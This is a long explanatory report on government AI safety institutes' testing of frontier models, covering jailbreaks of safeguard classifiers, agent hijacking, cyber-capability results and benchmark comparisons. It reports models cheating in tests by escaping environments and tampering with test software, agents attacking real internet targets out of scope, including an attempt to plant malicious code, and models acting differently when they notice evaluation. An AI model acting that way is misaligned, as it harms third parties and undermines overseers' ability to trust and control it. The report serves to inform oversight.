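OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) finally described two new security flaws that the US institute had found in ChatGPT agent. Under certain conditions, the flaws could have let a skilled attacker take control of the computer systems the agent was using in that session and impersonate the user on websites where the user was logged in. At first the institute's team thought OpenAI's protections made the flaws useless to an attacker. The team then combined the flaws with a way of hijacking the agent itself, and the full attack succeeded about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day of receiving the report.

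The institute had early access to the agent, but it also tested the security of the released product. OpenAI wrote the system card for the launch, so the card could not include flaws that testers found afterward. OpenAI did not tell the public about the two flaws until September, after it had fixed them.

According to OpenAI, the UK institute's team met OpenAI staff about once a week from May to August and submitted more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports on the biological safeguards of ChatGPT agent and GPT-5. Some reports concerned the monitoring models, which OpenAI retrained using the attacks the institute had found. Others concerned gaps in the product's setup that could let harmful material through unchecked. A third group led OpenAI to fix how it enforced its rules against users who broke them. The total is not directly comparable with the seven universal attacks in the July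 card, because it counts vulnerability reports over the whole period, while the card counts attacks on one product.

OpenAI also reported the UK institute's overall opinion that the safeguards had become substantially stronger. By the end of the work, finding a universal attack took sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings. This supports OpenAI's argument in the GPT-5 card that it would probably have caught a real attacker. However, this is OpenAI's summary of the institute's opinion, and it doesn't include the number of warnings.

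Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes tests of its Constitutional Classifiers, separate models that detect and block dangerous requests and answers. The institutes found that attackers could fool early versions by putting false information in a prompt or by disguising harmful text. Anthropic patched the first weakness and improved its detection of disguised text. One universal jailbreak exposed a more basic problem, so Anthropic redesigned the safeguard system instead of blocking that single attack. The institutes also built software that improves attacks automatically. It had recently produced another effective jailbreak, which Anthropic was still using to improve its defences at the time of publication.

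Anthropic gave the testers versions of its models with no, partial and full protection, so they could develop an attack in stages. They could also see the classifiers' scores while they worked. This was far deeper access than testers had in the 2024 tests of models named by colour, which used the standard customer interface. But Anthropic didn't report how many vulnerabilities the testers found, how long it took to find them, or any success rates. It usually credited "government red-teamers" without saying which institute had found what.

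The post also reports that the institutes tested the classifiers on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before deployment, which Anthropic had left out of its system cards. The May card's passage on government testing mentions only tests of the model's dangerous abilities, and the August card mentions no new government evaluations. Both accounts of Opus 4.1 can be true if Anthropic counted classifier testing separately from model evaluations, but a reader of the August card could easily have concluded that no government tester was involved.

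By July, both institutes had helped strengthen the classifiers on Opus 4, but Anthropic had not yet described the work publicly. That month, Transformer's *OpenAI hits the biorisk alarm with Agent* called the UK institute's contribution to ChatGPT agent the first case its author knew of in which a government body had directly made a model safer. The work on Opus 4 may have been an earlier case.

Neither institute published its own list of findings alongside the companies' posts. The UK AI Security Institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* consists of a few paragraphs that thank the companies for their access and link to their posts. NIST credited the US institute with helping to bring about concrete security improvements and referred readers to the same two posts. The institutes probably would not have done this if they had thought the posts were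 seriously wrong, so their endorsement is some evidence that the posts are accurate. But readers cannot tell from it whether the companies left out other weaknesses, particularly ones they had not managed to fix.

### Late and missing cards

When a government finding appears only in a system card, the developer also controls when the public sees it. Three releases in 2025 illustrate the possible consequences.

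Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March and published its first model card about three weeks later. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking safety commitments made at an international summit in Seoul in May 2024. Companies had promised there to be open about how they tested their models and to explain what part outsiders, including governments, played. The card would have been most useful in March, when people started using the model, even if Google's description of the release as experimental might justify calling the first results provisional.

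OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. This argument has some merit, since a developer can't write a long safety report for every minor release, but the developer also decides which releases count as minor. Anthropic handled a small update better in its Opus 4.1 addendum, where it at least published its automated test results and acknowledged that it had not arranged new government evaluations.

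xAI released Grok 4 in July with neither a system card nor safety results, and published a card in August. Transformer reported that Boaz Barak, a researcher at OpenAI, called xAI's handling of safety "completely irresponsible", and that Anthropic's Samuel Marks also criticised it. Both worked for competitors, but the fact they were complaining about was easy to check.

When a developer publishes no system card, outsiders can't tell whether a government tested the model and found something the developer did not report, or whether no government tested it. Readers had a short statement that both institutes had been involved with GPT-5, but when Grok 4 came out, its developer had published no account of whether either institute had been involved.

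### The Frontier AI Trends Report

The UK AI Security Institute published its *Frontier AI Trends Report* on 18 December 2025, drawing on two years of its own tests of more than 30 frontier systems. The report covers hacking, biology and chemistry, autonomous work, safeguards, loss of control, and effects on society. The institute pooled its results to show trends and did not label the models or companies.

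| Measure | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Success on software tasks that take a person at least an hour | under 5%, late 2023 | over 40%, mid-2025 |
| Length of hacking task that models can complete unaided | under 10 minutes, early 2023 | over an hour, mid-2025 |
| Success on 11 simplified self-replication tasks | under 5%, early 2023 | over 60%, summer 2025 |
| Expert time needed to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse | 10 minutes | over 7 hours, on a system released six months later |

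The institute estimated that the length of hacking tasks that models could complete was doubling about every eight months. In 2025 it tested the first model that could complete any of its expert-level hacking tasks. In biology, non-experts who used frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. The confidence interval ran from 2.8 to 7.9, so it is fairly clear that the models helped, though the size of the effect is uncertain.

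The institute reported that the best models beat biology experts by up to 60% on its open-ended questions. This figure is easy to misread because it is relative to the experts' score of 38%. The best model would therefore have scored about 61% (0.38 × 1.6 ≈ 0.61), which is a large lead, but it would still have gotten many questions wrong.

Outsiders can check parts of the report. The comparison of open and closed models uses data from METR and the company Artificial Analysis, and one of the software tests is public. The institute had also published a paper on its self-replication tasks and explained how it calculated its error bars. It normally ran each task ten times per model. It warned that its results might understate what models can do, because it often couldn't train them further and didn't always tailor the surrounding software to each one. When it improved that software for one leading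 model, the model's score on a set of hacking tasks rose by nearly ten percentage points.

However, readers can't connect most of the institute's own results to a product. The institute reported that basic, widely available attacks still worked on some recent systems while others took experts many hours to break, but it didn't name the systems. The colour names used in 2024 had caused the same problem for buyers. Without the real names, researchers also can't test the same models to check the results.

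The jailbreak figures show how much can depend on this missing information. The change from ten minutes to more than seven hours comes from one test on each of two leading systems. The attackers used a publicly known weakness in the first test but had to develop a new attack in the second. Both tests concerned biological misuse, one of the best-defended areas, and the institute stressed that progress was much more limited on other subjects and for some other systems. The UK government's press release for the report, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, nevertheless presented the result as a roughly 40-fold improvement "between model generations" and referred to "huge strides". If the two systems came from different companies, which outsiders cannot check without the systems' names, the comparison may mostly show that one company had invested more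 in safeguards.

The press release also overstated the evidence on loss of control, saying that no model in the tests had shown harmful or spontaneous behaviour. The UK AI Security Institute's finding was narrower. It used an automated monitor to search more than 2,700 records of past tests for signs of deliberate underperformance, and found no model that wrote down an intention to underperform. The institute acknowledged that the monitor could have missed some cases. It also reported that a few times, models noticed that they were being evaluated and acted differently.

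Pooled results suit some readers, such as a minister who wants to know how quickly hacking abilities are improving and doesn't need the name of each model. For that purpose, the institute's trend lines are probably better evidence than company cards that use different tests. AISI also passes findings from its evaluations to national-security partners and foreign counterparts, according to the factsheet that accompanied the report, while the public received the averages and the best scores.

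### The ministerial answer of January 2026

Two weeks after the *Frontier AI Trends Report* came out, a parliamentarian asked the government whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given the UK institute access to their latest frontier models equivalent to what it had received from Google DeepMind. According to the question, Google DeepMind had given the institute access to Gemini 3 before release.

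Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, replied on 14 January 2026 that the government does not give "a running commentary" on the models it is testing or has access to, because of "commercial and security sensitivities". He added that the institute aims to publish results where these sensitivities allow (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

This question concerned pre-release access to models that were already public, so answering it would not have revealed an upcoming launch. Confirming tests of an unreleased model would be different, because competitors would learn that the model existed and perhaps that its launch was near. OpenAI and Anthropic had also repeatedly disclosed the institute's involvement. For xAI and Meta, the commercial risk may have been that a truthful "no" would embarrass them. That would harm their reputations without exposing trade secrets, though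 an institute that depends on voluntary access has reason to worry about it.

Security is a stronger reason to withhold test results than to withhold which models the institute had access to. Details of a jailbreak could help an attacker, and a list of untested models might suggest where to look for weak safeguards. But an attacker learns nothing about how to attack a model from knowing that it was tested, and the government had allowed the institute to name Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 in 2024.

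Narayan could have made a better argument for refusing. If ministers confirm access whenever a company has granted it, people will take any refusal to answer as a sign that the company hasn't. Refusing every such question avoids this, and governments refuse to confirm or deny intelligence operations for the same reason. Refusing is much less effective once companies announce their own cooperation, because people can then compare those that have with those that haven't. Parliament could read in OpenAI's and Anthropic's system cards that the institute had tested their models, but the minister's answer gave it no way to find out whether the institute had tested xAI's or Meta's.

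## 2026: the UK institute publishes results on named models

The UK institute published a report on Claude Mythos Preview, with the model's name in the title, three months after Narayan declined to tell Parliament which models the institute had access to. Anthropic had announced the model on 7 April 2026. The institute published more reports on named models through the year, several within a few weeks of the model's release.

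By 26 October, AISI had five such reports on its list of posts, and a sixth appeared on 1 December. A May update and a July study of cheating also name models, though only in the text and not in the title or summary. Including them brings the total to eight. Nearly all of this work is about hacking.

### Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5

Anthropic had made unusually strong claims about Mythos Preview. According to Epoch AI, a research group that compiled the public evidence, the company considered the model so dangerous that it launched an initiative worth more than $100 million to secure critical software. Most outsiders couldn't check these claims because Anthropic did not make the model generally available. Sceptics thought the company was exaggerating, and a developer stands to gain from a reputation for building the most powerful model.

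The UK institute was able to test Claude Mythos Preview, and published the results in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. The model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level hacking tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. It was also the first model to finish "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

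With only ten attempts, three successes are compatible with a true success rate from about 7% to 65%, so the average number of steps is probably the better measure of the model's lead.

The institute also gave reasons its results might understate the model's ability. It capped each attempt at 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes), and Mythos Preview was still making progress when it reached the cap. The model also failed to complete a range called Cooling Tower, which imitates an industrial control system, but it got stuck in the office part of the network, so the failure is weak evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment.

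The main caveat was that the ranges had no active defenders, so the institute said it could not be sure that the model would be able to attack well-defended systems. The law firm Stephenson Harwood thought the institute had confirmed some of the substance of Anthropic's claims, while the journalist Tom Quinn wrote that the matter was still undecided. Both readings are fair, because the institute confirmed that Mythos Preview was a real advance but left open whether it was as dangerous as Anthropic believed.

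The institute's next report covered OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* lists scores on expert-level tasks of 71.4% for GPT-5.5, 68.6% for Mythos Preview, 52.4% for GPT-5.4 and 48.6% for Claude Opus 4.7. GPT-5.5 finished "The Last Ones" in 2 of 10 attempts.

GPT-5.5's lead of about three points over Mythos Preview means little. The institute had given Mythos Preview 73% weeks earlier, and the model's score changed by more than three points between the two reports. On the range, the two models differed by a single attempt. But the institute showed that a second company had built a model of roughly the same ability, which made Mythos Preview look less exceptional. Sceptics went further and pointed out that the launch of GPT-5.5 had not led to a cyber catastrophe. That argument is weaker than it looks, because the institute measured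 only ability, and harm also depends on safeguards, defenders, and whether anyone tries to misuse the model.

On 13 May, the institute published results for a newer version of Mythos Preview. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) quotes the institute as saying that this version finished "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. No model had finished Cooling Tower before.

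The same update revised the institute's estimate of how fast hacking ability was growing. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that by February 2026 the institute had cut its estimate of the doubling time for the length of hacking tasks models could complete from eight months to 4.7. That raised the implied growth from about 2.8 times a year to about 5.9 times. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were well ahead of even the faster trend, though the institute could not tell whether they marked a new trend or a single jump.

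### Five models that cheated

On 21 July the institute published a study of cheating in its own cyber tests. The institute defined cheating as using a shortcut that was outside the task's scope or that the rules explicitly banned, and ran each of five models 475 times. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) gives the rates.

| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
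|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | 7.8% |

These rates come to about 67 runs for GPT-5.4 and 37 for Mythos Preview. If the runs were independent, chance would be unlikely to produce a gap that large, but it could easily produce the gaps among the three OpenAI models. The models searched the web for answers, got around the limits of their test environment, or interfered with the software that ran the test. When testers asked afterwards, the models described their actions as wrong less than half the time.

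Cheating makes capability scores harder to interpret. Testers will overrate a model's hacking ability if they don't notice that it found the answer online. But a model that escapes its test environment has shown a hacking skill that the test was not designed to measure. The institute found cheating in all of its cyber evaluations, and developers who run similar tests have no obvious reason to expect less of it.

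The study also shows that a government tester can compare models from competing companies more easily than a developer can. System cards mostly compare a company's new model with its own earlier ones. The UK institute had access to models from two competitors, could run the same tasks on both, and had no product of its own to protect.

### Unauthorised actions on the live internet

A week after the cheating study, models went outside the scope of another UK test and acted against real targets. On 28 July the institute's security team noticed unusual data transfers out of its research systems during a routine cyber evaluation. The team contained the incident within about an hour, and AISI published an account on 4 August.

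The institute had run the evaluation 122 times with several models. In 10 of those runs, an AI agent (a model that works through a task by itself, using software tools) took unauthorised action on the live internet. The institute counted 19 such actions. *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (Muncaster, 2026) attributes 17 to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project but failed. The institute knew of no real-world harm from any of the actions.

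The institute's choices made the incident possible. It had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block hacking. According to OpenAI, the instructions listed the networks the agents could attack and several systems that were off limits, but didn't specify how the agents could use the open internet. The tasks were nearly impossible, which may have led the agents to try unusual approaches. Nobody was monitoring the runs as they happened.

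In a passage from the technical paper that the blogger Simon Willison quotes, the institute says it is uncertain how far Mythos 5 recognised that it was acting against real people. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing* noted that neither model was on sale in the tested configuration.

Models from both companies took these actions, and that finding is firmer than the split of 17 to two. The split is a poor guide to which model is more dangerous, because a comparison would need the number of runs each model had and because a single agent took several of the actions.

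Within a week, the institute reported its own mistakes along with the models' behaviour. That speed is only modest evidence of a general willingness to publish, because the institute might have found it difficult to stay silent. The incidents had affected people outside government, and Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that another testing organisation disclosed similar incidents on the same day. In October the institute followed up with posts on its new security measures and on why Mythos 5 had behaved as it did.

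### GPT-6 Astra in a simulated version of the incident

The institute based a new test on recent cases of this kind. The model received a difficult hacking challenge that earlier attempts had failed to solve, and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. The model could not reach any real systems, because other language models generated the responses of every computer and website. The institute then looked for supply-chain attacks, which reach victims through software they already use, against targets outside the scope of the challenge.

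The institute tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release, with the cyber classifiers off, and published its findings on 28 September. Astra completed a supply-chain attack in 29.2% of runs, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none. Astra often asked for permission first, which the older models never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes took as approval.

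Readers of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) had seen some of these findings 25 days earlier. OpenAI gave the institute's alignment tests about 500 words, compared with about 200 for all of the government testing in the GPT-5 card a year before. The passage in the Astra card includes the following results:

- Astra went out of scope in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions left open whether it could use the internet.
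- It did so in 2 of 500 runs (0.4%) when the instructions ruled this out more explicitly.
- It often tried to ask the user for permission (81%), and sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated messages (27%).
- The institute found no case of Astra sabotaging AI safety research in a separate test.

The drop from 12% to 0.4% suggests that clear instructions prevent most of this behaviour. However, one attack in every 250 runs could still be a serious problem for a model that companies run many thousands of times a day.

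The 12% and 29.2% figures are hard to reconcile. They probably come from different sets of runs, since OpenAI said in the card that the institute was still doing follow-up experiments. Readers should be careful about combining them.

The biggest weakness of the test is that Astra often considered that its surroundings might be simulated, and sometimes correctly identified inaccuracies in the simulation. If it attacked only when it had correctly concluded that nothing was real, the results would be much weaker evidence of how it behaves outside a test. The institute pointed out that other companies' models had wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before acting out of scope in earlier incidents. A model's belief that it is in a simulation is therefore not much of a safeguard.

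### The Zero Energy range

In April the institute had promised to build harder ranges with defences. The result was Zero Energy, which imitates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. The institute spent five months on it with the American security company SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. The model had to gain administrative control of the research part of the network without hints. Unlike "The Last Ones", Zero Energy had no deliberately planted route to the goal.

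The institute published the results on 1 December. The numbers in the table come from Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) and Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*.

| Model | Completed runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
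| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Luck is a much less likely explanation here than for Mythos Preview's three successes in ten. If GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate were below about 74%, it would have had less than a 2.5% chance of solving all 12 runs. The institute had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve the range. Its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, told The Guardian he had expected the range to last "a lot longer", according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

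But the range was easier than the institute intended, because a mistake in a router's setup let the models reach protected internal systems from the start, although they still had no passwords. The institute also turned off one of Windows' main protections for stored credentials because it worked badly with the test software. The network had automated defences but no security staff to notice and respond to an intruder. It was small, had no real users, and ran entirely on the fictional company's own machines, whereas most real companies depend on cloud services.

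Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, warned against treating the results as proof that AI could reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British companies' networks on their own, because many are less secure than the simulated one. He advised organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as out of date.

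Haigh also expected open-weight models to reach a similar level during 2027, based on the institute's estimate that they trail the best closed models by four to six months. Counting from Astra's release in September 2026, that would mean between January and March 2027. The estimate builds on a July report in which the institute found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well on cyber tests as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months.

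### The institute's findings beside the developers'

Mythos Preview and Astra provide the best opportunities so far to check a developer's account of its model against a government's. The table separates Astra's hacking ability from its tendency to stay within the limits of a task because the comparison gives a different result for each.

| Model and subject | Developer's conclusion | Institute's conclusion | Same question? | Same conclusion? | Who published first |
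|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, hacking ability | dangerous enough to need a large defensive programme | a clear advance; threat to well-defended systems unproven | partly | partly | Anthropic |
| Astra, hacking ability | can attack well-protected systems by itself | solved a hardened mock network in every completed run | broadly | yes, with caveats | OpenAI, by about three months |
| Astra, staying within scope | better than GPT-5.6 Sol | worse than GPT-5.6 Sol | related, but different tests | no | OpenAI, by 25 days |

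Anthropic's Mythos Preview system card has a separate chapter on hacking, but it was the company's claim about the world's most critical software that attracted attention. The UK institute tested the model on set tasks and weakly defended mock networks. Its results make Anthropic's claim more believable but don't test all of it.

The two accounts of Astra's hacking ability support each other. OpenAI had concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold, the highest level in OpenAI's policy, after the model broke out of a browser's protections and took full control of a hardened operating system. OpenAI staff supervised these laboratory tests, which used real software. The institute used a mock network instead and reached a similar conclusion. CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy* described that conclusion as support for OpenAI's rating. OpenAI's card also contains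 some contrary evidence. The private tester Irregular saw Astra solve 86 of 226 challenges on real software and hardware, but saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

A developer is unlikely to overstate a danger that forces it to restrict its own product, so agreement on this point is a fairly easy test of OpenAI's honesty. Its claims about Astra's behaviour are a harder test. In its launch announcement, OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model and cited a test in which GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time and Astra never did. The institute ranked the two models in the opposite order, with 29.2% for Astra and 6.3% for Sol.

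Both results can be right, because OpenAI placed a tempting but forbidden target inside the test environment, whereas the institute simulated an open internet with many potential targets. OpenAI had built its test in response to a July evaluation in which its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI may have taught Astra to avoid that kind of mistake without making it reliable in less familiar situations. Six days after release, OpenAI added to the card that the absence of observed failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings.

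Other evidence favours OpenAI. When it replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff, its monitor flagged seriously misaligned behaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol. The evaluator Apollo Research found that Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of one test, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. Apollo cautioned that low rates like this were not substantial evidence, because Astra often recognised that it was being tested and the testing period was only three days. Astra probably behaves better than Sol in everyday coding work, but OpenAI's 0% was too reassuring about Astra's behaviour when a hacking task is very hard and the internet appears to be open.

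OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing the institute's unflattering findings at launch. But its account of the institute's tests does not compare Astra with Sol, and that comparison contradicts the card's claim that Astra is better at staying within its authorised scope. The institute may not have had the figures for Sol by 3 September. Either way, readers learned of the contradiction only because the institute published its own report.

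### Why the institute could publish more

The institute's list of posts contains no announcement of a new policy on naming models, so most explanations for the change rely on inference.

Money and staff help to explain why the UK institute could publish more than its American counterpart, but they don't explain the timing very well. The UK institute is far better funded, and a range like Zero Energy is expensive to build. The list has 33 posts for the whole of 2025 and about 40 for the first ten months of 2026, an increase of roughly half in the annual rate, but reports with a model's name in the title or summary went from one to five. The institute also had a sizeable technical team in 2024, when it used colour names to conceal which models it had tested.

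The developers' cooperation is better documented. In July 2026 Narayan told Parliament that the institute had pre-deployment access to recent core models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026). After the critical September report, OpenAI still let the institute test a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra. Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* dates that test to 10–13 November. This is one case, but it is some evidence against the fear that developers will withdraw access if an institute publishes named results.

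It is less certain that the companies agreed to each publication, because the terms of access are usually confidential. Companies have reasons to welcome some of these reports. A high hacking score supports a developer's claim to have the most capable model, and Anthropic's warnings about Mythos Preview were easier to believe once a government had tested it. These reasons don't apply to the September report on Astra, which contained little that was favorable to OpenAI.

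Access alone has not been enough to produce a named report on Google's models. Google gives the institute models before release and signed a new research agreement with it in December 2025, yet no Gemini model appears in the title or summary of any of the institute's 2026 posts. Google may have withheld consent, or the institute may have thought its models less urgent to report on.

Public concern after Mythos Preview probably also encouraged the institute to publish results on named models. Anthropic had made an alarming claim, and the institute was one of the few organisations that could check it. The pressure was greater by December, when an AI-assisted attack had disrupted Britain's online benefits system for days and an AI safety summit was due at Buckingham Palace. The prime minister saw the Zero Energy findings before publication, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka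 modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. Ministers' interest in the results is documented, but the claim that it led the institute to publish is an inference. The institute had also begun naming models before anyone outside Anthropic was worried about Mythos. Its November 2025 post on alignment tests named three Claude models, one of them a pre-release version.

The last explanation is that cyber results can be published without helping anyone carry out an attack, as a success rate, a number of steps or a cost in dollars. Publishing them also lets companies learn what the models can do and repair their systems sooner. The institute ended its April report with advice on basic security, and the NCSC published its own advice alongside the December report. The most convincing reason for the institute to have started with hacking is that such warnings are useful, although neither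 organisation gave this as the reason for naming models.

### Where named results are still rare

Biological and chemical weapons are the largest gap. On 26 October the institute published two posts on biology, but they concern specialised tools more than the chatbots most people use. In one, the institute examined whether removing dangerous material from the training data of open-weight protein models makes them safer. It found this effective, but further training might undo it. In the other, it tested whether coding agents could rebuild published biological AI tools from limited information, since restricting access to a tool achieves little if an agent can rebuild it. Neither post names a model in its title or summary.

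The institute tests general-purpose models in biology and chemistry, but the UK government did not name the models when it announced the results in December 2025. A plausible reason is that the public can do less with these results than with hacking results. A company can patch its software after a warning about hacking, but hardly anyone outside government can prepare for a new pathogen. The risk of helping attackers is a less plausible reason for treating the fields differently. A score reveals no more about how to carry out an attack in biology or chemistry than in hacking, and naming the most helpful model could direct attackers to it in any of these fields.

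The institute also usually doesn't say whose systems it has jailbroken. In February 2026 it described an automated method for finding universal jailbreaks in the best-defended systems, and in July it described its attacks on the monitors that AI companies use internally. Neither post's summary names the companies whose systems were involved. The institute has a better reason for discretion here, because some of the weaknesses may not have been fixed yet.

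For evidence on biological risk, the public still depends on developers and the private testers they hire. OpenAI's Astra card includes a test by SecureBio in which Astra, with its safeguards on, refused 82.9% of the requests it should have refused. GPT-5.6 Sol had refused 66.2%. The institute has published no named result on Astra's biological safeguards to compare with those figures.

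## September 2025 to December 2026: the US institute reports on Chinese models, then stops publishing

While the UK institute moved from pooled results to reports on named models, the US institute published separate reports only on Chinese ones. In June 2026, White House officials told it to stop issuing public assessments. It published two more on Chinese models in July and appears to have published none since.

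### DeepSeek and Kimi K2

The US institute published its evaluation of DeepSeek on 30 September 2025, nine months after its report on o1. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the institute tested three of the company's models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) on 19 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). It also ran OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 for comparison. Some benchmarks were public, and the institute had built others privately with universities and federal agencies.

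The best American model beat V3.1, the strongest of the three, on almost every benchmark. The gap was widest in software engineering and hacking, where the American model solved over 20% more tasks. One American model performed about as well as V3.1 and cost 35% less on average.

The security results were worse for DeepSeek. The institute tested agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in something an AI agent will read, such as an email, so that the agent works for the attacker. Agents running on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times more likely to follow such instructions than agents running on American frontier models. In the simulated tests, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details. With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

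The institute also measured how often the models repeated inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party claims, and found that DeepSeek's models did so four times as often as the US models. The joint reports of 2024 had included no such test.

Commerce Secretary Lutnick said the evaluation showed that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". The scores support the first claim for that autumn's models, but they support the second less strongly, because a company running an open-weight model on its own servers can add filters and restrict what its agents may do.

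The report on Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking followed on 12 December, five weeks after the model's release. The table shows some of CAISI's scores, as percentages of tasks solved.

| Benchmark | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4 | gpt-oss | Kimi K2 Thinking | DeepSeek V3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench (hacking) | 73.5 | 46.9 | 49.5 | 40.0 | 40.0 |
| CVE-Bench (hacking) | 65.6 | 66.7 | 42.2 | 50.5 | 36.7 |
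| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 63.0 | 66.7 | 42.6 | 56.2 | 54.8 |
| GPQA (science) | 86.9 | 78.8 | 71.2 | 83.8 | 79.3 |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 91.8 | 82.2 | 82.3 | 93.1 | 86.2 |

The institute called Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model at its release but only a modest improvement on V3.1. That seems a little harsh, since the model scored almost 14 points higher on CVE-Bench and narrowly beat GPT-5 on one of the two mathematics tests, though it clearly trailed on the other. It also trailed both GPT-5 and Opus 4 on hacking and software tasks. Its answers agreed with about 26% of the Communist Party's talking points when it was asked in Chinese, but only 7% in English.

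The comparison columns also gave readers a government score for a named American model, which they could not get from the institute in any other form. Anthropic had reported that Opus 4 solved 22 of 39 Cybench challenges (56%) in its May 2025 system card and 16 of 35 (46%) in the August one. The institute's figure of 46.9% is close to the second. This is only a rough check, because the number of attempts and the surrounding software can change such scores a lot, but readers could not have made it from the 90 words on government testing in Anthropic's May card.

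### DeepSeek V4 Pro and the eight-month gap

On 1 May 2026, CAISI published its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, which it had tested in April. DeepSeek's own results put the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, both about two months old. CAISI put it level with GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

The choice of tests explains much of the disagreement. The institute used nine benchmarks, including two whose tasks DeepSeek should not have been able to see in advance. One was PortBench, in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language, and the other was a restricted set of abstract puzzles from ARC-AGI-2.

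| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.4 mini | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (software, public) | 81% | 73% | 79% | 74% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science, public) | 96% | 87% | 91% | 90% |
| PortBench (software, private) | 78% | 41% | 60% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (puzzles, restricted) | 79% | – | 63% | 46% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | 71% | 32% | 46% | 32% (estimated) |

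V4 Pro was within five points of Opus 4.6 on the first two tests and at least 14 points behind on the other three. This pattern could arise if the model saw public test questions during training, or if its developer reported the benchmarks on which it does best. The institute said it had committed to its benchmarks in advance, which makes it harder to accuse it of choosing tests that DeepSeek would fail.

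To turn all these scores into one figure, the institute borrowed a method from school examinations. It treats each model as a student with an ability θ and each task as a question with a difficulty δ. The chance that a model solves a task depends only on the gap between them:

*p* = σ(θ − δ)

Here σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. When ability equals difficulty, the model has an even chance of success. The institute finds the values of θ and δ that best fit the results, then rescales them so that each 200-point increase in ability multiplies the odds of success by about three.

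V4 Pro scored 800 on this scale, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, Opus 4.6 should succeed about 75% of the time. GPT-5.5's 460-point lead over V4 Pro multiplies the odds by about 12.5 (3 to the power of 2.3), so it should succeed about 93% of the time. The institute then compared V4 Pro with the trend in American scores to estimate the gap in months.

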